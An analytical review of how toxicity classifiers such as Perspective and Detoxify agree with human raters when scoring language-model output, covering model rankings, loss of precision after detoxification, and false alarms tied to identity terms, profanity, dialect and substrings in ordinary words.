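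Welbl and colleagues drew 30% of their texts from those whose prompt and continuation together scored above 0.5, and the other 70% from the lower half of the scale. When they averaged the human ratings, they weighted the texts to correct for oversampling the high scores. This method lets a small sample include enough high-scoring texts to study and still yields an estimate for ordinary output. However, toxic texts with low scores remain hard to find, and the few that turn up carry large weights, so the estimate is noisy.

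Percent agreement is especially sensitive to the base rate. When nearly every response is safe, a classifier can agree with people almost all the time and still count more than twice as many unsafe responses as they do. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026) provides an example, though it uses a safety classifier, which labels responses safe or unsafe, rather than a toxicity classifier. It compares the classifier's verdicts on output from Qwen2-7B with the joint verdicts of two annotators. After the researchers edited the model to make it safer, the classifier and the annotators agreed on 96% of the English responses, but the classifier counted seven unsafe responses and the annotators counted three.

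Pooling texts from several systems can also inflate a correlation. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025), which tests programs that rewrite toxic sentences politely in nine languages, computes Spearman correlations across the pooled outputs of all the systems. If one system leaves most insults in place and another removes them, a measure can correlate well with human ratings just by separating one system's outputs from the other's, even if it ranks the outputs within each system poorly.

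Agreement with human ratings also depends on the score threshold for calling a text toxic. RealToxicityPrompts and Si's study use 0.5, and Howard's uses 0.3, while Welbl and colleagues describe 0.7 to 0.9 as advisable for moderating comments. A higher threshold flags fewer harmless texts but misses more toxic ones. Spearman correlations need no threshold because they use the whole ranking, but they don't show how many texts a given threshold would flag wrongly.

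### Agreement on which model is worse

Researchers who test language models often only want to know which of two models writes more toxic text. A classifier can rank the two models correctly even if it scores many individual texts wrongly.

Let π be the share of a model's texts that are toxic, t the share of toxic texts that the classifier flags, and f the share of harmless texts that it flags by mistake. The share of all texts that it flags is then

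q = πt + (1 − π)f = f + π(t − f).

If t and f are the same for both models, any difference in q comes from π. As long as the classifier flags toxic texts more often than harmless ones, the model with the larger share of toxic text gets the higher flag rate. Both flag rates include the same false alarm term, f, which cancels out when researchers subtract one rate from the other.

For example, suppose 10% of model A's texts and 4% of model B's are toxic. The classifier catches 80% of toxic texts from either model and wrongly flags 6% of harmless ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 texts from each model. The last column shows the results if the classifier wrongly flags 12% of B's harmless texts instead of 6%.

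| Per 1,000 texts | Model A | Model B | Model B with twice the false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Toxic and flagged | 80 | 32 | 32 |
| Harmless but flagged | 54 | 58 | 115 |
| All flagged | 134 (13.4%) | 90 (9.0%) | 147 (14.7%) |
| Precision | 60% | 36% | 22% |

When its false-alarm rate is the same for both models, the classifier ranks the models correctly, though nearly two-thirds of the texts it flags from B are harmless. It also understates the difference, because A writes 2.5 times as much toxic text as B but its flag rate is only 1.5 times as high. A stricter threshold can bring the ratio of flag rates closer to the true ratio. If the classifier caught only 50% of toxic texts but wrongly flagged just 1% of harmless ones, it would flag 5.9% of A's texts and 3.0% of B's.

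If the false-alarm rate for B is 12%, the classifier ranks the models in the wrong order. The order reverses once that rate passes about 10.6%, where B's flag rate equals A's (0.04 × 0.80 + 0.96 × 0.106 = 0.134). The ranking can therefore stay correct despite many errors, provided that they are about equally common for both models.

Misses also offset some of the false alarms in an estimate of the overall amount of toxic text. In the chatbot study by Si and colleagues, Perspective flagged only about a fifth more sentences than people found toxic (recall of 0.64 divided by precision of 0.53 is about 1.2), even though almost half of its flags were wrong. This was partly luck, because the numbers of misses and false alarms need not be similar.

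Classifiers can also score far more texts than people can. Howard and colleagues generated more than 57 million replies, too many for any research team to read. Large samples reduce chance differences between models. Suppose people rate 100 texts from model A and 100 from model B, and A's true rate of toxic text is six percentage points higher. The measured gap has a standard error, the typical size of its chance variation, of 3.6 points, so B could easily look as bad as A in an unlucky sample. If a classifier instead scores 10,000 texts from each model, it measures a smaller gap of 4.4 points, but with a standard error of only 0.4. So if its error rates are the same for both models, a mediocre classifier with 10,000 texts from each can rank them more reliably than excellent raters with 100.

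A classifier with fixed weights, such as a downloaded copy of Detoxify, also gives the same text the same score every time, so other researchers can repeat the comparison exactly. It spares people from reading the texts, too. When Welbl and colleagues surveyed their annotators, 62% said at least once that the work harmed their well-being more than similar tasks without toxic language.

### What human raters have found about model rankings

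The best evidence that these advantages hold in practice comes from Welbl and colleagues, who had people rate output from eight versions of the same model, seven of them detoxified in different ways. They report that average human ratings largely rose with Perspective's average scores, even though individual high scores were less reliable for the detoxified versions than for the original. However, all eight versions had the same architecture and drew on the same web collection. Models from different companies may differ more in what they write, and so in how often classifiers wrongly flag it as toxic.

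Solaiman and Dennison (2021), in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, found a similar pattern in GPT-3 models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 80 question-and-answer texts expressing chosen values, such as opposition to unhealthy standards of beauty. They also trained control versions on excerpts from books and Wikipedia. Perspective and three human evaluators then scored the same answers to questions on sensitive topics.

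The values-trained models had lower average toxicity scores from Perspective and better ratings from people. But people rated how well an answer fitted the chosen values, on a scale from 1 to 5, not how toxic it was. An answer that politely endorses harmful standards of beauty would deserve both a low rating for values and a low toxicity score. So the study shows that two related measures favoured the same models, which is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of Perspective's scores with human toxicity ratings.

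In a more recent test, *CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used Detoxify to compare three versions of Meta's 2024 model LLaMA-3-8B: the original, one steered by an existing method, and one steered by the paper's own method. Both methods shift the activity of selected attention heads, which are components of the network, while the model generates text. Two of the authors then rated outputs for 60 prompts without knowing which version had produced them.

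| Version of LLaMA-3-8B | Average Detoxify score | Share rated toxic by people |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Existing steering method | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| CausalDetox | 0.25 | 0.18 |

The Detoxify column averages results across the three datasets the prompts came from, and it covers many more outputs than the two authors rated. The Detoxify scores and human ratings put the versions in the same order and show similar relative improvements. CausalDetox lowered the Detoxify score by 26% and the human figure by 23%.

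However, there are too few human ratings to confirm the full ranking. The two steering methods differ by about 0.02 in the human ratings, or roughly one text in 60, and chance alone could shift each figure by about five percentage points. Wang and colleagues report that the raters agreed with each other on 87% of outputs, but not how often Detoxify agreed with them on individual texts. Their results are therefore consistent with the claim that Detoxify can rank versions of a newer model correctly, but they are not a strong test of it.

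### When false alarms are unevenly spread

The ranking becomes doubtful if one model writes more of the harmless text that a classifier tends to flag. The same applies to comparisons between prompts or groups of people. In Welbl's study, the standard model continued two sets of tweets, one in African-American English and the other in "White-aligned English". By Perspective's scores, the probability of toxicity was 0.72 for the first set and 0.59 for the second. Human raters found almost no difference, with average ratings of 0.11 and 0.10.

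Perspective already gives tweets in African-American English higher scores (0.36 on average, against 0.26), so more false alarms on continuations in the same dialect would explain the result. The two measures aren't fully comparable, because the probability of toxicity reflects the worst of 25 continuations and the human figure is an average. The human samples are also too small to rule out a modest real difference. Still, someone with only Perspective's scores would have concluded that the dialect of the prompt made the model considerably more toxic, and the human ratings give little support for that.

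The same concern affects the main result of Howard and colleagues. They gave models sets of pictures that differed only in the race and gender of the person shown, and looked for large differences in Perspective's scores within a set. In the sets with the largest differences, a picture of a Black man or woman produced the highest score 40% to 50% of the time. These pictures made up two of the twelve in each set, so chance would give about 17%.

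Perspective agreed less with the human raters on replies that mentioned a Black person. The authors found that it had flagged some harmless replies because they mentioned the person's race along with a weapon, including one that described a police officer with a gun in her holster. False alarms of this kind could account for part of the difference between groups, although the models may well have written worse things about Black people. Scoring millions more replies would measure the combined bias of the models and the classifier more precisely, but it would not separate the two.

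A modest number of human labels can reveal how large the problem is. If people rate a sample of texts from each model, researchers can estimate t and f separately and solve the flag-rate formula for the true share of toxic texts:

π = (q − f) / (t − f).

For model B, which has the higher false-alarm rate, this gives (0.147 − 0.12) / (0.80 − 0.12) = 0.04, the correct 4%, which puts the models back in the correct order. But if researchers estimated B's false-alarm rate f at 10% instead of 12%, they would get a toxic share of 6.7%. Errors in f matter more when a model writes less toxic text, so researchers need the most human ratings for the least toxic models.

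## Why do high scores become unreliable after a model has been detoxified?

Developers usually check a detoxified model with a classifier trained on web comments. In 2021, Welbl and colleagues also had people rate the output. The raters confirmed that detoxification made the output less toxic, but they judged most of the continuations that still scored high to be harmless. Both findings can be true if detoxification removes a larger share of the toxic texts than of the false alarms.

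### Three ways to detoxify one model

Welbl's team trained a standard language model on C4, with 1.4 billion parameters (the numbers that a network adjusts during training). They then tried three detoxification methods, separately and in combination.

One detoxification method was to filter the training data. The team scored C4's documents with Perspective, deleted every document above a threshold and trained a new model on the rest. Thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. Only 0.6% of C4 documents score 0.5 or higher, so the strictest filter deleted about 130 documents for every one that scored that high.

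Another detoxification method was to filter the model's output without changing the model. The model writes a continuation, and a separate classifier scores its toxicity. The program accepts the first continuation that scores below 0.01. If none of four attempts does, it uses the one with the lowest score. The team filtered with the BERT network it had trained on Civil Comments, to avoid using Perspective to both filter and evaluate the text.

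The team also steered the model with PPLM, using a penalty to keep its predictions close to those of the unsteered model. PPLM's small classifier was trained on Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments. All three methods therefore relied on a classifier trained on online comments, as did the test.

The combination reduced the probability of toxicity, as measured by Perspective on 20-token continuations, from 0.87 to 0.08 for toxic prompts and from 0.44 to 0.01 for non-toxic ones. The best earlier result, from GPT-2 steered with PPLM, was 0.49 for toxic prompts and 0.17 for non-toxic ones. Because the classifier makes errors of its own, Welbl and colleagues doubted that scores so close to zero could still measure progress, so they turned to human raters.

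### What the raters found

The raters saw 300 texts from each version of the model and judged whether each continuation added to the toxicity of its prompt. The team oversampled high scores, aiming to draw 15% of each sample from the top quarter of Perspective's scale.

As models were detoxified, average human toxicity ratings mostly fell along with Perspective's scores, but the two diverged for continuations that scored above 0.75. In a summary on DeepMind's website, Welbl and colleagues show that Perspective's average score for this group stayed around 0.85 no matter how strongly they detoxified the model. Under the strongest methods, the average human rating of the same texts dropped almost to zero, so most of these high-scoring continuations were false alarms.

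The team also computed the Spearman correlation between human ratings and each classifier's scores. The probability of toxicity in the table is based on continuations of up to 100 tokens, the same length the raters read.

| Version of the model (2021) | Probability of toxicity, toxic prompts | Perspective and raters | BERT classifier and raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
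| Steered with PPLM | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Training data filtered at 0.2 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Training data filtered at 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Output filtered | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Training data filtered at 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Data filtered at 0.05, output filtered | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| All three methods | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.60 |

Perspective's correlation fell from 0.49 to 0.30 after the strictest data filter, and to 0.17 when the team added the output filter. The drop was steeper among the highest scores. For scores above 0.75, the correlation fell from 0.65 in the standard model to 0.13 with the same data filter on toxic prompts, and from −0.11 to −0.33 on non-toxic prompts.

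Agreement improved at the low end of the scale. The correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.59 for toxic prompts with scores below 0.25, and from 0.00 to 0.46 for non-toxic prompts with scores between 0.25 and 0.5. So the strict data filter did not make Perspective worse at ranking the model's output at every score level.

### How a filter lowers precision

Most high scores can become false alarms as a model improves. In a hypothetical sample of 10,000 texts from a language model, 500 are toxic. The classifier flags 450 of the toxic texts and 190 of the harmless ones, so its precision is 450/640, or 70%. The developer then adds a filter that removes 95% of the toxic texts and half of the falsely flagged ones, and the model replaces them with harmless texts that the classifier doesn't flag.

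| Per 10,000 texts | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 500 | 25 |
| Toxic and flagged | 450 | 22.5 |
| Harmless but flagged | 190 | 95 |
| All flagged | 640 | 117.5 |
| Precision | 70% | 19% |

After detoxification, four out of five texts the classifier flags are harmless, even though it performs as well as before or better by the usual measures. It still catches 90% of toxic texts, and its false-alarm rate on harmless text has halved from 2% to about 1%. The number of flags correctly shows that the model has improved but understates by how much, since flags fall by 82% and toxic texts by 95%.

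The change in precision depends only on how many flagged texts of each sort survive the filter. In odds,

new odds = old odds × (share of flagged toxic texts that survive / share of falsely flagged texts that survive).

Before filtering, the flagged texts included 450 toxic texts and 190 false alarms, so the odds that a flagged text was toxic were 450/190 = 2.37. The filter leaves 5% of those toxic texts and 50% of the false alarms. Multiplying the odds by 0.05/0.50 gives 0.237, or a probability of 19%. If the filter removed 95% of the false alarms too, precision would stay at 70%. If it removed only 2% of them, precision would fall to 11%. The base-rate correction described earlier would predict 10%, because it assumes that harmless texts score as they did before.

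The number of false alarms that remain depends on how similar the filter is to the grader. If their errors were unrelated, the filter would remove the grader's false alarms no more often than it removed other harmless text, so nearly all of them would remain. If the filter were identical to the grader, it would remove every flagged text and measured toxicity would fall to zero, even though the 50 toxic texts that the grader had missed would still be there. Welbl's team used a different classifier for the output filter, which avoided this problem but meant that false alarms could remain.

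In practice, filters and graders share some errors because they learn from similar comments. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found that detoxification methods rely partly on spurious correlations in toxicity datasets, meaning features that often accompany toxicity but aren't toxic themselves. A filter that does this will also remove some of the harmless texts that the grader wrongly flags. The share of one half in the example is an illustration, and the true share may differ for every pair of classifiers.

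The results for output filtering fit this explanation. With filtering alone, Perspective's correlation with the raters fell from 0.49 to 0.35, while the BERT classifier's stayed about the same (0.59 and 0.62). Most texts that pass the filter have a BERT score below 0.01. If Perspective gives such a text 0.9, the two scores conflict, and BERT had been more accurate on this model's output. So the filter probably left in many texts that Perspective wrongly rates as toxic.

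The BERT classifier's remaining high scores may still point to real toxicity, even though the program used its scores to select texts. A text keeps a high BERT score only if all four attempts failed, which happens mostly when the prompt pushes the model hard towards toxic language.

Filtering the training data works less directly, by changing what the model learns. Welbl and colleagues measured the change through the loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to each actual next token. After the strictest filter, the loss rose by 0.17 on documents scoring below 0.1 and by 0.90 on those scoring 0.5 or more. The typical probability of a token therefore fell by a factor of about 1.2 (e^0.17) in the first group and 2.5 (e^0.90) in the second. The filtered model was much less likely to write the sort of text that Perspective flags.

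These losses do not separate toxic documents from harmless ones that Perspective flagged by mistake, so they cannot show which kind the model lost faster. It plausibly lost the toxic kind faster, because a model needs examples of abuse to write it fluently but can produce a false alarm by combining ordinary words from harmless documents.

Among continuations scoring above 0.5, the share that mention the word "gay" rose from 4.1% in the standard model to 30.2% after the strictest data filter. The ratio of high-scoring continuations with the word to those without it therefore grew about tenfold, which shows that the filter removed some high-scoring texts far more thoroughly than others. This is not a direct measure of false alarms, because some of the texts with the word were toxic.

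### How strong is the evidence?

The drop in correlation from 0.65 to 0.13 is the weakest part of the evidence, because correlations within a narrow band of scores are low even for an excellent classifier. Suppose a classifier's scores are exactly right as probabilities, so that 80% of the texts scoring 0.8 are toxic, and are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The correlation between the scores and yes-or-no verdicts is then the standard deviation of the scores divided by that of the verdicts.

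Over the whole scale, this gives a correlation of 0.289/0.5 = 0.58. Between 0.75 and 1, the scores vary much less, so the correlation falls to 0.072/0.331 = 0.22. Averaging several raters per text, as Welbl's team did, would raise both figures but leave the second far below the first. A correlation of 0.13 in the top band is therefore not much worse than a perfectly calibrated classifier might get, and the standard model's 0.65 is more surprising.

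Both figures also rest on very few texts. Each version had 75 texts with toxic prompts, divided among four bands, or about 19 per band if they were evenly spread. At that size, the 95% confidence intervals overlap widely, running from roughly 0.28 to 0.85 for the standard model and from −0.34 to 0.55 for the filtered one. For non-toxic prompts, the standard model's correlation in the top band was already slightly negative, so there was hardly any agreement to lose.

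The claim about false alarms does not depend on these correlations. A narrow band of scores lowers a correlation, but it does not in itself lower the share of texts in the band that people call toxic. The sampling plan called for 45 texts per version in the top quarter. If raters found 20% of those texts toxic, the 95% interval would be about 11% to 34%. That would be enough to show that most of the texts were false alarms, but not whether the toxic share was closer to one in ten or one in three.

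The result for the version with all three methods is suggestive at best, because it rests on only three texts. The team tried 35,000 prompts on the strictly filtered model with PPLM, instead of the 10,000 it used for the other PPLM version, but only those three texts scored in the top band after it added the output filter. Even if raters called all three harmless, up to 63% of such texts could still be toxic, since at that rate three harmless texts in a row would turn up about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). The small count also shows that the fully detoxified model rarely scored high.

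The correlations over the whole scale are more reliable because each one uses 300 texts. By a standard approximation, the fall from 0.49 to 0.30 is nearly three times its standard error, and the fall from 0.49 to 0.17 is more than four times, so neither is likely to be due to chance.

Part of the decline must come from raters calling fewer texts toxic in the detoxified versions, which lowers the highest possible correlation. But a much higher correlation than Perspective's was still possible, since the BERT classifier reached 0.43 on the same texts where Perspective got 0.17, and 0.54 where Perspective got 0.30.

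Garbled text does not seem to be the cause either. In every version, raters found between 97% and 98% of the continuations comprehensible and about as many grammatical. However, the team had removed degenerate PPLM samples before the test, so PPLM may still sometimes damage the text.

PPLM doesn't fit a simple rule that detoxification makes Perspective less reliable. With PPLM alone, the correlation was 0.59, which is 0.10 higher than for the standard model, though that difference could be chance. Part of the reason is that PPLM barely detoxified this model on toxic prompts, where toxicity was most common. It lowered the probability of toxicity there only from 0.86 to 0.80, so plenty of real toxic text was left for Perspective to detect.

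That can't explain the version with all three methods, which was among the least toxic and still had a correlation of 0.49. The reason may be that its sample had only three texts in the top band, where false alarms pull the correlation down. The other versions were supposed to have 45 each. With so few of those texts in the sample, Perspective's ranking of the rest could agree with the raters quite well. If so, we can't learn much from the 0.49 about whether a high score can be trusted.

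### Newer models

The conditions that produced these false alarms in 2021 are now common, because developers tune most chat models to avoid abusive language and the models' outputs score low even without a filter. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) used Perspective to compare several models with versions trained further to follow instructions. On non-toxic prompts, the toxicity probability fell from 20.3% to 2.6% for LLaMA 3.1 8B and from 21.7% to 4.7% for Mistral 7B. The paper describes this measure as the average score across several outputs, so its values may not be comparable with those from RealToxicityPrompts.

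If tuning removes real toxicity faster than false alarms, most of what Perspective still flags in these models could be harmless. Only human ratings of the flagged texts can show whether this is so, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated Welbl's comparison of high-scoring texts across increasingly detoxified versions of one model.

The closest recent evidence comes from *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, which tested Qwen2-7B using Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general language model, as the safety classifier. Before the edit, Gemini counted 84 unsafe English responses and the annotators counted 88. After the edit, Gemini counted seven and the annotators counted three. Gemini and the annotators agreed on 96% of the responses both times.

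If the counts are out of the 100 prompts in the test set, there were four disagreements before the edit and four after it. The two counts also differ by four each time, so within each set of responses the disagreements must all go in the same direction. Before the edit, Gemini missed four unsafe responses, and every response it flagged was unsafe. After the edit, it missed none, but four of its seven flags were wrong. Precision fell from 100% to 43% while agreement stayed at 96%. Seven flags are very few, and unsafe answers are not the same as toxic ones, but this is the pattern we would expect from selection, and it appeared with a classifier that did not learn from comments.

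The same paper describes the opposite error, which it calls pseudo-detoxification. Some edited models just repeated a single word, and the classifier labelled this output safe. Stronger edits tended to produce fewer unsafe responses but more repetition. Because a low score after detoxification can mean that the model has stopped producing usable text, the researchers added a separate program to detect repetition.

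The 2026 test of CausalDetox was not designed to find false alarms. Wang and colleagues had raters judge only continuations of toxic prompts, where real toxicity is more common and precision should therefore be higher than on ordinary prompts. The original model and the two steered ones also produced similar shares of toxic output, whereas the example above has a twentyfold reduction.

Some high scores for a tuned model's text also appear to be correct. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) prints completions of RealToxicityPrompts prompts by Mistral-Nemo-Instruct, a tuned model from 2024, that Detoxify scored at 0.995 or higher. One is a line of dialogue about a murder, full of swearing. The paper calls these texts toxic, and many raters would probably agree, at least about the language. But a few examples chosen to illustrate a point can't show how common false alarms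 are among high scores.

As those completions illustrate, Detoxify also gives a wide range of toxic texts almost the same score, just below 1, so differences between these scores carry very little information. Ranking those texts by score would be close to arbitrary, even if every one of them were toxic.

Researchers could not repeat the 2021 experiment exactly, even with the original texts. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw retrained Perspective without letting users select an older version and without publishing a log of changes. If the result were different today, the cause could be the new classifier or the new language models, and researchers would need to rate texts from both periods to tell which.

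A new version of the experiment would not take much work. One hundred high-scoring texts from each version of a model would be enough to estimate the share of false alarms to within about ten percentage points. If one continuation in a thousand scores above 0.75, finding a hundred would require generating 100,000 continuations, or 25 for each of 4,000 prompts. With three raters per text, each version would need 300 human judgements, about a third of what Welbl's team collected.

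## Which kinds of generated text are misjudged?

Classifiers tend to flag harmless text that shares words with abuse, such as text that mentions a minority group or contains a swearword. They tend to miss hostile text that uses only ordinary words. People's comments also contain both kinds, but language models produce them in different proportions, which vary from model to model.

### Identity terms

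The best documented false alarms involve words for groups of people. In the output of the standard model that Welbl and colleagues tested in 2021, the word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of all continuations and 4.1% of those that Perspective scored above 0.5. By Bayes' rule, a continuation with the word was about six times as likely as the average one to score that high (4.1/0.7 ≈ 5.9). With the strictest data filter, the share of high-scoring continuations that mentioned "gay" rose to 30.2%, and the share that mentioned "muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%.

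These figures alone don't prove that Perspective was wrong, because a model trained on web pages may well write worse things about gay people than about others. One member of Welbl's team therefore read 50 random continuations and judged 32% to be false alarms, 34% to be toxic and 34% to be unclear. Precision was between 34% and 68%, depending on how the unclear texts are counted, but this is a rough estimate because only one person judged the 50 texts. One of the harmless texts quoted in the paper recommended a city for a gay and lesbian weekend break and scored 0.80.

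Word frequencies in the training comments are a likely explanation. Suppose 8% of comments are toxic, as in Civil Comments, and a word appears four times as often in toxic comments as in harmless ones. The odds that a comment with the word is toxic are then 4 × 0.08/0.92 = 0.35, or a probability of 26%. A classifier that learns to raise its score for this word makes fewer errors on comments overall. But it will also raise the score of a travel guide or wedding announcement that contains the word, even though the word isn't a sign of toxicity there.

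According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw found early on, in its own tests, that the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic, and it published the result and ran a public competition to reduce such errors. Detoxify's "unbiased" model was trained on data from that competition.

*HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested hate speech classifiers on text from six language models. The researchers gave each model three negative and three positive or neutral prompts about each of 34 identity groups. They also repeated the prompts inside jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to make a model ignore its safety training. At least two of the researchers labelled each reply as hateful, not hateful or a refusal, and a third settled disagreements. After they removed the refusals, 3,641 hateful texts and 4,197 that were not hateful remained.

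Hate speech is a narrower category than toxicity, so Shen's team used Perspective's identity attack score instead of its toxicity score. Perspective reached a precision of 0.774 and a recall of 0.867, from which we calculate that it flagged about 920 of the 4,197 harmless texts, or 22%. Since the prompts all asked about an identity group, 22% is roughly the false-alarm rate for harmless text about such groups, at least when half the prompts invite hostility.

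Detoxify's "unbiased" model had a precision of 0.69, against 0.72 for its "original" model. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) reran both models on the same texts with different thresholds and got 0.73 for "unbiased" and 0.72 for "original". The competition data used to train the "unbiased" model did not clearly reduce false alarms on generated text in either test.

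Shen's team also compared how well Perspective performed on generated text and on human-written posts from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. The table gives the F1 score for four groups, here averaged over the hateful and harmless classes.

| Group the text is about | Posts by people | Generated text |
|---|---|---|
| Gay people | 0.804 | 0.667 |
| Lesbians | 0.836 | 0.675 |
| Bisexual people | 0.847 | 0.751 |
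| Straight people | 0.757 | 0.834 |

Perspective did better for the three minorities than for straight people on social media posts written by people, but worse for all three on generated text. A developer who had checked the classifier for this bias on those posts would therefore have wrongly concluded that generated text was not a problem. Each group has only about 230 generated texts, but a gap of 0.17 between gay and straight people is too large to be chance.

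An F1 score does not show whether the errors were false alarms or misses. To see which words most affected the classifiers' scores, Shen and colleagues replaced each word in 1,000 texts with a placeholder and recorded how much the score changed. "Gay" had the largest influence on Perspective and on the two other classifiers they examined this way. This is consistent with an excess of false alarms but does not prove it, because the word should also matter in a hateful text, where removing the target may remove the identity attack.

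Becker and colleagues give a clearer example, a generated text in which the speaker calls gay people awesome and is glad to be gay. Several classifiers flagged texts like this one. They report that Perspective wrongly flagged 508 texts about gay people and rightly flagged 87, but those counts cannot be correct, since their larger dataset has only 314 texts about that group. They also suspect that their own thresholds caused the problem, because it disappeared when they used the original HateBench results.

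### Friendly profanity

In HateBench, Perspective wrongly flagged 53.7% of GPT-4's harmless texts, compared with 18.5% of GPT-3.5's. Profanity was also more common in GPT-4's harmless texts, appearing in 53% of them, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's. In some, GPT-4 praised a group of people and swore for emphasis.

GPT-4 wrote 726 harmless texts and 321 hateful ones. Perspective flagged 53.7% of the harmless texts, or about 390. Even if it also flagged every hateful text, its precision would be only 321/(321 + 390), or 45%.

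Shen and colleagues' figures suggest that Perspective recognised hateful text from GPT-4 at least as well as hateful text from GPT-3.5, although they conclude that classifiers struggle to recognise hate speech from newer models. Perspective's F1 scores, combined with the false-alarm rates and the number of texts of each kind, imply that it caught about 94% of GPT-3.5's hateful texts and about 98% of GPT-4's. Nearly all its errors on GPT-4's texts were false alarms.

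People had no trouble with the same texts. The next table shows, for each model, the agreement among Shen's raters (Krippendorff's alpha) and Perspective's F1 score.

| Language model | Agreement among raters | Perspective's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.951 | 0.878 |
| GPT-4 | 0.961 | 0.621 |
| Vicuna | 0.930 | 0.885 |
| Baichuan2 | 0.910 | 0.855 |
| Dolly2 | 0.714 | 0.809 |
| OPT | 0.610 | 0.715 |

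OPT's texts were hard for both the raters and the classifier, as we would expect of rambling or ambiguous text. Raters agreed most on GPT-4's texts, but Perspective did worst on them. The agreement figures probably include refusals, which are easy to recognise and so raise agreement slightly, but ambiguity still can't explain Perspective's result on GPT-4's texts.

Could profanity explain all of it? Let a be the false-alarm rate for harmless texts without profanity and b the rate for those with it, and suppose both rates are the same for the two models. Then

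0.83a + 0.17b = 0.185 for GPT-3.5, and

0.47a + 0.53b = 0.537 for GPT-4.

The solution is a ≈ 0.02 and b ≈ 1.00, so profanity could account for the whole increase only if Perspective flagged practically every harmless text with a swearword and almost none without. That is possible but would be surprising. Shen and colleagues also found that GPT-4's texts had a more varied vocabulary and less natural phrasing, which may have added to the errors.

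The result gives little evidence of what ordinary users of GPT-4 saw. Becker and colleagues noticed that jailbreaks led models to swear even when the content wasn't hateful, so much of the friendly profanity may come from the jailbreaks. When they repeated the procedure, neither jailbreak still worked on GPT-4. Swearing also occurs in ordinary use when a user asks for dialogue or a casual tone, but HateBench doesn't measure how often.

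Whether friendly swearing counts as a false alarm also depends on which score a researcher uses. A crude compliment should clearly get a low identity attack score, but the general toxicity score also covers rude language, and some readers would find the compliment rude. Detoxify's documentation, quoted by Hartmann and colleagues, warns that the package scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". A researcher who compares a model that swears in a friendly way with one that never swears will therefore partly be measuring politeness.

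### Dialect

A classifier's score can also depend on how a text is written, regardless of its topic. Perspective gave continuations from Welbl's standard model a higher probability of toxicity when the original tweets were in African-American English (0.72) than when they were in White-aligned English (0.59), while human ratings were almost the same for both. Given the standard errors of the human ratings, the real difference between them could be anywhere from about −0.08 to 0.10.

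Perspective also scored the tweets themselves above 0.5 more often when they were in African-American English (27.9%) than in White-aligned English (15.4%). Language models tend to continue in the style of their prompt, so the continuations probably picked up features of the dialect that raise the score.

Detoxification widened the relative gap. After the strictest data filter, the probability that at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt scored above 0.5 for toxicity was 0.22 for African-American English and 0.14 for White-aligned English. If every continuation carried the same independent risk, the chance that a single one scored above 0.5 would have been 1.4 times as high for African-American English before filtering and 1.6 times as high afterwards. Human toxicity ratings of the filtered model were slightly lower for African-American English (0.02) than for White-aligned English (0.04),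 but with 100 texts per set that difference is too small to be meaningful.

The selection effect from the previous section would produce this pattern if the filter removed real abuse faster than dialect-related false alarms. A developer who looked only at Perspective scores would think the model had become less toxic but more unequal, and might search the model for a bias that is largely in the classifier.

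### Slurs inside ordinary words

Some false alarms involve text that has nothing to do with people. Welbl and colleagues print seven continuations, from a model with both strict data filtering and output filtering, that Perspective scored between 0.81 and 0.95. They say that most are false alarms but don't name a cause, so the last column of the table is an inference from the printed texts.

| Subject of the text | Perspective score | Possible trigger |
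|---|---|---|
| A Belgian-style ale | 0.90 | "spiciness" |
| Salmon and oysters | 0.90 | "spiculatus", in a species name |
| Television ratings | 0.95 | Unclear, perhaps the channel name "SPIKE" |
| Music production software | 0.81 | "Idiot", in the product's name |
| A lemony drink | 0.89 | "spiciness" |
| Truffle oil | 0.87 | "spiciest" |
| Lessons for double bass and bassoon | 0.95 | "spiccato", a bowing technique |

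Five of the seven texts, on subjects as unrelated as beer, oysters and music lessons, contain the letters "spic", which on their own form a slur against Hispanic people. Because people misspell and disguise insults in comments, many classifiers break words into pieces or use short strings of characters, as Wulczyn's early models did. Such a classifier may detect the slur inside "spiciness" but not the harmless word around it. The music software is a simpler case because its brand name is an ordinary insult.

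Seven texts that the researchers picked as examples can't show how common the problem was. The output filter may also have made the problem look more common by removing a larger share of the toxic texts than of the harmless texts that Perspective flagged as toxic.

A researcher could test the explanation by replacing "spiciness" with "heat" and scoring the text again. The test would have to be run before Perspective closes, and the result would apply only to the current network, which could have the same weakness as the one in Welbl's study or a different one. Detoxify's fixed models will remain available for the same test. Words cut off at the token limit cause similar false alarms. Researchers can avoid those by removing unfinished sentences, but that would not help with "spiciness", which is a complete and correct word.

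### Quotation and counterspeech

Counterspeech, or text that answers or criticises abuse, often repeats an insult in order to condemn it, as do news reports and history lessons. For example, "It is vile to call refugees vermin" contains nearly the same words as the insult it rejects. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gligorić and colleagues as evidence that classifiers label counterspeech as hateful. They attribute such errors to missing context.

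Counterspeech often contains the context needed to judge it, so a better classifier could get it right. Judging a reclaimed slur, by contrast, may depend on knowing who is speaking. But even people find quotation difficult to judge. Welbl's instructions did not specify whether quoted toxicity counts as toxic when the writer disagrees with it, and raters found this ambiguous.

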